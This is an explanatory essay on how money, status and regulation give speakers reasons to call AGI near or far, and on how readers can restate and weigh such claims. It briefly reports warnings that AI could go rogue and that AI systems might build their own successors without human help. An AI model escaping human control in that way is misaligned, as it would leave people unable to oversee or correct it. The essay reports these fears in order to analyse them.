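# Incentives behind public claims that AGI is near or far, and how to allow for them

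## Public claims about when AGI will arrive, and why the speaker's interests matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. People disagree about when it will arrive and whether it already has. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". Other public figures think it is years or decades away, or that the idea is too vague to date. Company leaders, researchers, campaigners, commentators and video creators all make such claims, and nearly all of them stand to gain or lose by what they say, so readers have to decide how much weight to give each claim.

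A predicted date for AGI means little unless the speaker defines AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. *The Myth of AGI* (2025), by the industry critics Hanna and Bender, quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, deliberately leaves out economic value and defines AGI as matching the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. The choice of definition can shift a forecast by years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, separates "minimal" AGI, which handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from "full" AGI, which can also produce new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after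 minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI will arrive, ideally given as probabilities over a range of dates. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord explains why a single year is not enough. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a prominent voice for early dates. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that is as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, which is much wider than most people would assume on hearing "2028".

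A bullish claim is a public statement that AGI is near, whether the speaker welcomes or fears it, and a sceptical claim is one that AGI is far off or that current methods will not reach it. What counts as a short or long timeline has changed. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant ten to twenty years. His example of a long timeline now is that of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

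### How soon, and how good

Whether AGI is near and whether it would be good are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers have defenders, or nearly so.

Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, made a clear "soon and good" claim in January 2025, at Donald Trump's press conference announcing Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure. He said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and spoke of the beginning of a golden age. The warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 were "soon and bad" claims that machines would reach AGI by the end of the decade, go rogue and perhaps destroy humanity. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) reject those warnings in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*. They call the expectation of imminent AGI baseless, and they think the race to build it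 could hasten irreversible climate change. Their position is "far and bad", although the harm they fear comes from the race and would occur even if AGI never arrived.

People who think AGI is both far off and good are harder to find. The nearest examples are Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, whom Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes as pioneers of AGI research. Goertzel worked towards thinking machines when colleagues thought the idea crazy, and he finds that Astra lacks a creative spark. Bach says that a truly intelligent system would not need to devour the entire internet. Both fit the category only loosely, since a person can doubt today's systems and still expect better ones soon.

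The distinction matters because a speaker can have an incentive that depends only on the date. A near date is useful both to an investor raising money for data centres and to a campaigner who wants a law against building superintelligence, though they disagree about almost everything else. Their agreement that AGI is near is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Ord also gives an innocent reason for this agreement. Enthusiasts and worriers both focus on early dates because an early arrival would matter so much, while more cautious speakers focus on the dates they think most likely. Some of these people could assign the same probabilities to the same dates and still sound as if they disagree.

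### Why readers depend on someone's word

Few readers can work out a date for themselves, partly because they cannot inspect the strongest systems. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced it. Outsiders could use Astra, but they knew only what OpenAI told them about the stronger model.

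Most people can't evaluate the technical arguments either. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical study of how a layperson should choose between rival authorities, calls a statement esoteric when the listener can't find out whether it is true. A statement can stop being esoteric over time. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether a solar eclipse would darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will know. AGI forecasts are a bit like this, except that the point at which they become checkable is less clear, and a reader who has to choose a career or vote on a law needs the answer beforehand. Specialists are only somewhat better off. The relevant evidence comes from so many fields that, in Ord's view, no one person is in a good position to judge it.

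Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to judge experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, evidence of interests and biases, and past track records. Interests are often among the easiest to find out about. Someone who cannot follow a paper on training methods can still find out who employs its authors.

### Three ways an incentive distorts what the public hears

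An incentive is anything a speaker gains or loses by making a claim: money, audience, funding, status, political influence or peace of mind. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs as evidence that incentives and conclusions are correlated. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

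That is a big gap, and at least three different things could produce it.

The researchers may have knowingly described a weak drug more favorably than they thought it deserved. Similarly, a founder might privately expect AGI in 2035 but tell investors 2029.

Or the researchers may have come to believe what suited their interests. Goldman points out that interests can make even a sincere expert's opinions less accurate. His example is a witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly and whose reputation depends on each performance. An engineer whose share value and sense of purpose depend on AGI being close is in a similar position. So is a professor who has spent thirty years on a rival method and is now looking for flaws in the one that won the funding.

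The remaining possibility is a selection effect, a distortion that arises from who ends up speaking or being heard. It can occur without dishonesty or self-deception. The companies may have paid only for studies of drugs that already looked promising. The reports could then all be accurate and still mislead a reader who took them as a guide to new cancer drugs in general. Employers, funders and audiences can sort people in the same way. Suppose that 50 of 100 engineers expect AGI within five years. Forty of those 50 take jobs at AI companies because they think the work is momentous, but only ten of the 50 doubters do. A journalist who surveys the companies' staff will find that 80% expect AGI within five years, although nobody has lied or changed their mind.

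The right way to allow for a speaker's interests depends on how those interests have biased public claims. People who knowingly exaggerate say things they don't fully believe, so it makes sense to look at what they say under oath or do with their own money. Sincere believers pass those tests easily. An executive who puts a personal fortune into AI has shown that the optimism is real, but has shown much less about whether it is correct. To judge that, a reader needs the speaker's past predictions and the opinions of people who have studied the same evidence without the same stake. Where the bias comes from sorting, each speaker may be honest and reasoning well, so a reader needs to hear from the fifty engineers who work elsewhere rather than question each speaker more closely.

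### Cheap talk and the likelihood ratio

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Telling an interviewer that AGI will arrive by 2029 is close to cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing at the time and may lose little if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

Cheap talk can still be informative, and the likelihood ratio measures how informative. The ratio is the probability of hearing a statement if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the hypothesis is false. If a used-car seller praises every car on the lot, both probabilities are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and his praise should not change the buyer's opinion. If another seller praises 90% of the good cars and 30% of the bad ones, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3, so his praise is some evidence that a car is good, even though he also wants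 to make a sale.

The first seller is a standard case in game theory. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT, explains that if a speaker always wants the same response from the listener, cheap talk conveys nothing once both sides understand the situation. Talk can inform when the two sides' interests partly coincide. According to the entry *Cheap Talk* in the New Palgrave economics dictionary, the information gets noisier as the expert becomes more biased. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think economists are wrong when they assume, as they sometimes have, either that talk generally works or that nobody should ever believe it.

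Most people who talk about AGI fall somewhere between the two sellers. A chief executive wants investors this year but also wants them to believe next year's forecast. A reader can ask how likely the speaker would have been to make a bullish claim if AGI were far off, or how likely a critic would have been to dismiss a new model if it were a large step towards AGI. The discount on a statement is the weight it loses because the speaker might have made it even if it were false.

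A change in a forecast can be more informative than the forecast itself. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, and Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that this narrows Hassabis's earlier estimate. Hassabis already had reasons to sound optimistic when he gave that earlier estimate, so they do not easily explain the change, though pressure from more vocal rivals might.

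A ratio of 1 leaves the buyer's opinion unchanged, so the seller's uninformative praise is no reason to think the car is bad. Likewise, if a chief executive's forecast that AGI is near were uninformative, it would be no reason to think AGI is far away.

### Testimony and argument

All of this concerns testimony, where the listener relies on the speaker's word. Arguments need different treatment, and Samuel Johnson gave the classic statement of the difference in 1784. According to Boswell's *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D*, Sir James Johnston said he ignored barristers' arguments before the House of Commons because they were paid to make them. Johnson replied that one might disregard testimony that had been bought, but a good argument demands attention whoever makes it. Borrowing an image from Francis Bacon, he compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's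 strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which hits as hard when a child shoots it.

In the AGI debate, some critics address a forecaster's reasoning and others the forecaster's interests. Alan Chan and his co-authors, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argue that AI research is already highly automated, that it will be fully automated by 2028, and that AI progress will then accelerate dramatically. Hattiangadi and colleagues address that reasoning, though they may be wrong. They reply that progress also depends on hardware, data and training environments, and perhaps on discoveries in cognitive science that nobody has made, so a bottleneck in any of these could prevent the acceleration. Hanna and Bender address interests, writing that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. If they are right, readers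 should put less trust in those people's dates, but that would not show that AGI is far off.

Johnson's distinction is harder to apply in practice than he suggested. Chan's argument starts from how much of AI research is already automated, which outsiders learn largely from the companies doing the research. Goldman expects much of any expert's argument to consist of premises that a layperson cannot check. So a reader can judge the steps of an argument on their merits and still discount the premises that rest on an interested party's word.

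A motive for making a claim also doesn't show that the claim is wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. What they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. Todd has a stake in this result because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he scores his own forecasts as too slow. His scores also cover only near-term progress, so they don't show when AGI will arrive. Still, over those 18 months, a reader who ignored company leaders because of their motives and listened only to superforecasters would have judged AI progress less accurately.

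## Turning a public statement into a claim that can be checked

A reader needs to know what a statement commits the speaker to before asking how the speaker's interests may have shaped it. Often it commits them to very little. In an interview that Time ran around the start of September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that a year earlier he had not expected a short-term path to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. "Now I think it may happen," he added. He gave no date and no test for superintelligence, and "may" fits any outcome, so nothing that happens by 2030, or by 2040, could show that he was wrong. The critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls the interview a softball.

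It helps to rewrite a statement before judging it, filling in five things:

1. The capability. Which tasks will the system do, how well, compared with whom, and at what cost? If the speaker has defined AGI, use that definition.
2. The date. Convert "within three years" into a calendar date, counting from the day the speaker said it.
3. The probability. If the speaker only said "will" or "soon", write "none given".
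4. The conditions. Some forecasts hold only if chips stay plentiful, or only for one method of building AI.
5. The observation that would show the claim to be false, and who would make it.

The date of a statement matters because the same forecast has a later deadline if it is made later. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks was two to three years away. Kanchwala cites this alongside Hassabis's "two to three years" of October 2026. Amodei's window closes in January 2028 and Hassabis's in October 2029.

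If the speaker left out an item, such as a definition of AGI or a probability, the reader should record it as missing. A reader who fills it in is testing a claim the speaker didn't make.

### Why vagueness pays

A striking date for AGI gets attention immediately, but the embarrassment of a failed forecast comes years later, and only if people agree that it failed. Someone who never defines AGI can announce its arrival whenever that is convenient, or go on expecting it indefinitely. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, calls AGI a term of hype and proposes a new test for it. Sceptics can benefit from vagueness too. Goertzel's remark that Astra lacks a creative spark may be right, but he could say the same of any later model, whatever it did.

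A precise claim can also carry little risk for the person making it if nobody goes back to check it. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI smarter than any single human would exist around the end of 2025. On August 31, 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The newer claim is much easier to check, since one digital job that people still do better in January 2028 would refute it, but Marcus treats it as the old prediction with a later date. He also complains that most of the press prints Musk's forecasts without looking up the earlier ones. If so, Musk faces few consequences for being wrong.

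### Four current statements, restated

Demis Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, or between October 2028 and October 2029. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Press accounts of the interview give no probability. In April he had said AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck, and in June he said three to five years, give or take a year, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). His forecast therefore probably depends on a steady supply of chips, though he didn't state that condition.

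Hassabis has suggested testing a system by training it only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Passing would be very impressive, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Hardly any human could pass, so a system might match nearly everyone at nearly everything and still fail. It might also fail because too little text survives from before 1911 to train it well. The test would make his forecast checkable only if Hassabis said in advance that a failure in October 2029 would mean he had been wrong.

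Demis Hassabis has long used invention as a benchmark. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an interview in which he asked whether a system could invent the game of Go, not just play it. He said today's systems were still "pretty far away" from that kind of creativity, then immediately put AGI three to five years away. The two statements are compatible, but together they mean that he expects a large gap to close quickly, and a reader should look for his reasons.

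On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). In the interview that The Decoder reported, he had said 50% "by 2028". If that meant by the end of 2028, he has since raised his probability and made the deadline a year earlier. If it meant before 2028 begins, he has raised his probability and kept the same deadline.

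The capability is the hardest part of Legg's claim to check, because two honest judges could list different cognitive tasks as the ones most people typically perform. Legg also allows a 35% chance that minimal AGI won't arrive in time, so its absence in January 2028 would count only slightly against his forecast.

The most carefully defined forecast of the four comes from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

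Those dates are conditional. The institute asked for the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, and then for the year if it did. The median expert answered 80% to the first question. For the second, the expert medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives rough unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The year by which AGI is as likely as not is therefore in the late 2050s, not 2050. (This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people.)

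The question is also settled in an unusual way, by whether more than half of the panel agree that AGI exists. This makes it clear how the forecast will be judged, but panellists have to predict what their colleagues will say as well as what AI will do. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised an earlier report after readers pointed out an error over a question of this kind. Even the June 2026 post is not quite consistent, since a footnote describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

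Yann LeCun is the obvious choice for a sceptic of equal standing. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and now has his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026) describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In an interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on November 30, 2026, he said that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI (*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026).

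LeCun uses a calculation to argue that text is too narrow a source and that systems must learn from the real world. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly words), which at three bytes each is somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in slightly more than 100 terabytes through the eyes alone.

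But the calculation compares amounts of raw data, and each second of vision mostly repeats the one before. People born blind also reach human-level intelligence without any visual data, although they do have touch and hearing. So the numbers alone don't establish the conclusion, which may still be right.

Restated, LeCun's claim has a capability, a date of "never" and an implied probability close to 100%. Its most important condition is that it covers only systems trained on text alone. Developers already train leading models on images and other data as well, so if one of those models reached AGI in 2028, it would not disprove LeCun's claim.

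Some people on both sides are more specific. At the end of 2024 Marcus listed ten challenges for AI, some that ordinary people can do and some that only exceptional people can, and in September 2026 he wrote that AI had solved approximately none of them. The list makes his scepticism checkable, though a neutral judge should do the counting. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by forecasters who expect fast progress, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The choice is clear, but no company is likely to face it, so outsiders would have to infer what the company would choose from its hiring and spending.

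### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

LeCun's and Hassabis's statements could both be true, though they seem opposed, because Hassabis did not say that text alone would be enough. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google, argues in a DeepMind paper that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius and need simulated physical experience, a view that IT之家 notes is close to LeCun's.

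Hassabis and Legg co-founded the same company and both give dates around 2028, but for different milestones. Legg's date is for minimal AGI, while Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is closer to Legg's "full" AGI. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, Legg's interval of three to six years puts full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. That is more than a year after Hassabis's window ends, unless Legg has since shortened the interval.

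The widest gap is the 23 years between Legg's date of about 2027 and the panel's 2050. Full AGI in Legg's sense includes devising new scientific theories, so it seems at least as demanding as the panel's version, and he would expect it by about 2033. The harder standard therefore accounts for perhaps six of the 23 years. The panel's cost limit and the need for a majority to agree might account for a few more. The panel also answered in April and May, months before OpenAI released Astra. More than a decade of the gap is probably a real disagreement about AI.

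The main dispute seems to be how long it takes to get from AI that does many tasks well to AI that does nearly all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, so the panel also expected impressive systems soon. Before the survey closed, a new model had already reached the range the panel forecast for the end of 2026. But the experts put about twenty years between the software milestone and AGI, while Legg puts three to six between minimal and full AGI. The two pairs of milestones aren't the same, so the comparison is only approximate.

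### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A vague definition of AGI usually has no consequences for anyone, but for almost seven years Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the terms through the companies' announcements and press reports.

When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would end. The public definition of AGI, in OpenAI's charter, refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't say how to measure it. On paper, OpenAI gained from declaring AGI early, because it would keep the most valuable technology for itself, and Microsoft gained from a late declaration or none. But OpenAI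 needed a lot of capital for computing power, so it also had a reason not to cut Microsoft off too soon.

In December 2024 The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI still stood to gain from an early declaration, but it could no longer justify one by a model's intelligence alone. Microsoft, as one of those investors, gained from the high threshold and the delay. The sum doesn't necessarily reflect intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that fell well short of AGI, or build AGI and earn far less because rivals had built it too and prices had collapsed.

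The terms changed again on October 28, 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI had a lot to gain from early verification, which would end its revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to its confidential research methods. AGI would also end the exclusive right of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to offer OpenAI's models to developers. Microsoft still preferred late verification but had less to lose than before, because its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 even if AGI came first. It also owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, so it would indirectly recover part of any lost payments.

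On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a capped share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and an expert panel cannot end the payments early. Both Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, take the quoted phrase to mean that AGI no longer matters to the deal. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but gave up exclusivity, and OpenAI may sell all its services through any cloud provider.

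Since then, neither company has had anything to gain or lose under the published terms by declaring AGI early or late. Brockman's "we're there" in September therefore did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

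## What AI companies gain by saying AGI is near or far

The AGI clause was unusual because it gave a single announcement a financial value under a contract. Most of what AI companies gain by talking about AGI comes less directly, from investors, recruits, customers and governments, who don't all want to hear the same thing.

Investors care about the date because a data centre costs money now and its chips go out of date within several years, so AGI in 2045 would be no use to the owner of chips bought in 2026. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $100 billion data centre will return $60 billion if AI stays roughly as it is and $600 billion if AGI arrives while the chips are still useful. An investor who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in time expects $87 billion back and should refuse. At 10%, the expected return is $114 billion and the investor should pay. A company raising money therefore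 only has to move some investors from 5% to 10%, which a few confident interviews might do, without convincing anyone that AGI is likely to arrive in time.

Saying AGI is near also attracts staff, including people who fear it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Someone who thought AGI was a century away would have had much less reason to join.

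In politics, the usual argument based on AGI being near is that the country is in a race. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI and crypto czar", made this argument in October 2025 against state regulation, which he said could make the United States lose its lead over China. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Dario Amodei also appealed to national security, but to argue for tighter controls on AI chip exports to China. Both arguments are stronger if a decisive technology is close.

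### What a company gains by sounding calmer

In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026 it had softened that goal, as The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its own staff. They added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

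OpenAI may have changed the goal because the research looked harder than expected, but it also had reasons to sound reassuring. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), by September the AI labs were "in full panic" about how much the public disliked AI and data centres. Voters who fear for their jobs can press for restrictions, and customers may hesitate to build a business on something its makers call uncontrollable. AGI is also a problem for investors who mainly want a company with growing sales, because it could make today's business models obsolete, including those of the companies that build it.

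Altman and Pachocki are still bullish, though. In the same plan, they promise a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth and say that AI doing AI research will set the pace of progress within a few years. Quoting only half of the plan could make OpenAI sound either thrilling or modest.

A large company can also gain by dismissing AGI talk. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-declared AGI milestones were "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He may well have been right, but at the time Microsoft could have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had declared that it had reached AGI.

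### Chip makers and founders with a rival method

Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies competing to build AGI, so it gains from any claim that persuades them to buy more computing power, whichever of them wins. Jensen Huang's statement that AGI had arrived fits that incentive, since businesses that believe him will want chips to run it on. But Nvidia loses sales if governments conclude that AGI is too dangerous to sell to rivals, because export controls keep Nvidia out of part of the Chinese market. The most profitable story for Nvidia is that AGI is here or close, is safe, and needs a great many chips. In June 2025 Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. His disagreement fits Nvidia's interests, but many people who own no Nvidia shares also disagree with Amodei.

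Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop an alternative to language models called "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world behaves. If language models reached AGI in 2028, investors would have little reason to fund an alternative, so LeCun gains when people believe that language models won't lead to AGI. He doesn't gain from the belief that AGI is impossible or a century away, because his own investors also want a return.

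LeCun held this view long before he had a company to finance. In June 2022 he published a paper proposing that machines should learn models of the world, and he kept criticising language models while he worked at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. So the belief probably led him to start the company. But his scientific reputation was already tied to the rival method, and he now also has investors, who would make it harder for him to change his mind.

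### Whether exaggeration pays

The best evidence that companies benefit from fashionable claims comes from the dot-com boom. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied companies that added ".com" or something similar to their names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares gained about 74% more than comparable shares over the ten days around the announcement. Companies that did hardly any business on the internet gained as well. After the crash, Rau and other colleagues found that companies could raise their share price by removing ".com" from their names. Investors rewarded whichever story was in fashion, so an AI company might likewise benefit from mentioning AGI one year and avoiding the subject the next.

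The evidence on AI is weaker. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European startups classified as AI companies and found no sign in 40% of them that AI mattered to the product. It also found that AI startups raised 15% to 50% more per funding round than other software companies. The label may not be the reason, because AI startups may have needed more capital or had better prospects. Outside websites had also applied many of the labels, so the companies hadn't necessarily exaggerated. Nobody seems to have measured how claims about AGI, as opposed to AI, affect a company's value.

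US authorities punish false claims about AI, known as "AI washing". In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission announced five cases, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. These sums are small compared with the tens of millions of dollars a company can raise by making appealing claims.

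A founder accused of misleading investors about AI can even face criminal charges. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger with fraud over his shopping app, Nate. He had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, and he raised more than $40 million. According to the prosecutors, the automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

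But all these cases concerned what a product did at the time. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether software or a person in Manila was filling in the forms. "We will have AGI by 2029" is a forecast, and to punish it as fraud the authorities would generally have to show that the speaker didn't believe it or was hiding facts that made it misleading. A 1995 US law also shields listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts if they add meaningful warnings, although it doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Executives therefore take very little legal risk when they exaggerate what a model will do in 2029, compared with exaggerating what it does today. For this reason, it makes sense to trust a company's claims about its current models more than its forecasts, at least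 when those claims are specific.

### The charge that warnings are advertising

So far a near date has mostly meant good news for investors. AI companies also say their technology could be catastrophic, and some critics see this as a sales technique too.

Critics say that talk of AGI helps AI companies in at least two ways. First, warning that a product could escape human control also promotes it, by implying that it is impressive. Second, talk of AGI distracts policymakers from other issues. *AGI Hype*, an essay on an AI risk forum, compares rules written for today's AI with rules written for AGI, both if AGI arrives and if it doesn't. It argues that if AGI doesn't arrive, rules for today's AI will limit the industry's power, while rules for AGI will leave it free to profit. If AGI does arrive, the effect on the industry is unclear under either kind of rule. The essay concludes that AI companies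 do best by keeping policymakers' attention on AGI and away from intellectual property, transparency and the concentration of power.

That conclusion depends on treating "unclear" as "equal". If AGI arrives and governments have written strict rules for it, the companies could lose a great deal, perhaps including permission to build it. The argument also assumes that attention to one danger takes attention from the other. That will sometimes be true, because legislators have limited time, but a law requiring companies to disclose what their models can do could help with both.

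Sacks's third accusation was that fear helps a company get the regulation it wants. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was going. Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", 404 Media reported. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry or company bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

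Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm Greylock had invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys". Sacks was also a venture capitalist, so both men had ties to companies that regulation would help or hurt.

Sacks's version is easier to check than the others because it implies which laws Anthropic would support. If Anthropic wanted regulation to hold back smaller rivals, it should have favoured rules that cost small companies more than large ones. It was the only major AI lab to back California's SB 53, which mainly requires transparency from the leading labs. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic and excludes nearly every startup. That counts against Sacks's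 claim, although Anthropic also opposed a federal plan to block state AI laws for ten years, and some of those laws might have been harder on small companies.

### Two weeks in June 2026

The timing of AI companies' warnings looks like the strongest evidence for the charge that they are advertising. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, observed that within two weeks both companies had warned about the pace of AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public.

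The Miami Herald noted that Anthropic filed on June 1, 2026, and published a warning, *When AI builds itself*, three days later. The warning was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic said this hadn't happened and wasn't inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". OpenAI's plan and filing both came on June 8.

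The coincidence is weaker than it first appears. By Stan's own account, OpenAI's new model came out in late April. Neither company called for an immediate halt, although headlines suggested that they had. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and expected to do so itself only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Altman and Pachocki wanted an international body able to slow development when necessary, and they said so in a document mostly about the benefits of AI.

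The timing is still some evidence. For a rough estimate of how much, suppose an AI company publishes prominent warnings at random times, one every two months on average. The chance of at least one appearing in the fortnight of its filing is then about 20%. If a company that used warnings as advertising had a 60% chance of publishing one in that fortnight, the likelihood ratio would be 3. If the company normally warned once a month, the chance of a coincidence would be about 37% and the ratio would be 1.6. These companies warn often, so 1.6 is probably closer to the true ratio.

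The warning's content matters more than its date. Anthropic's evidence that AI might soon build itself was largely evidence that its own product worked very well. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. On a test of speeding up a small model's training, Claude's average speedup had risen from about threefold to about 52-fold in a year. A customer comparing coding tools would find these figures useful, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have presented its evidence of danger without also advertising Claude.

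On the other hand, an advertiser would probably have left out some of the text. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. It also disclosed a weak result from a test of research judgement. When its researchers had taken a wrong turn, the best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time, but when the researchers had chosen well, models did so only about 20% of the time. Candour can also be good advertising, though, and the caveats were less prominent than the claims.

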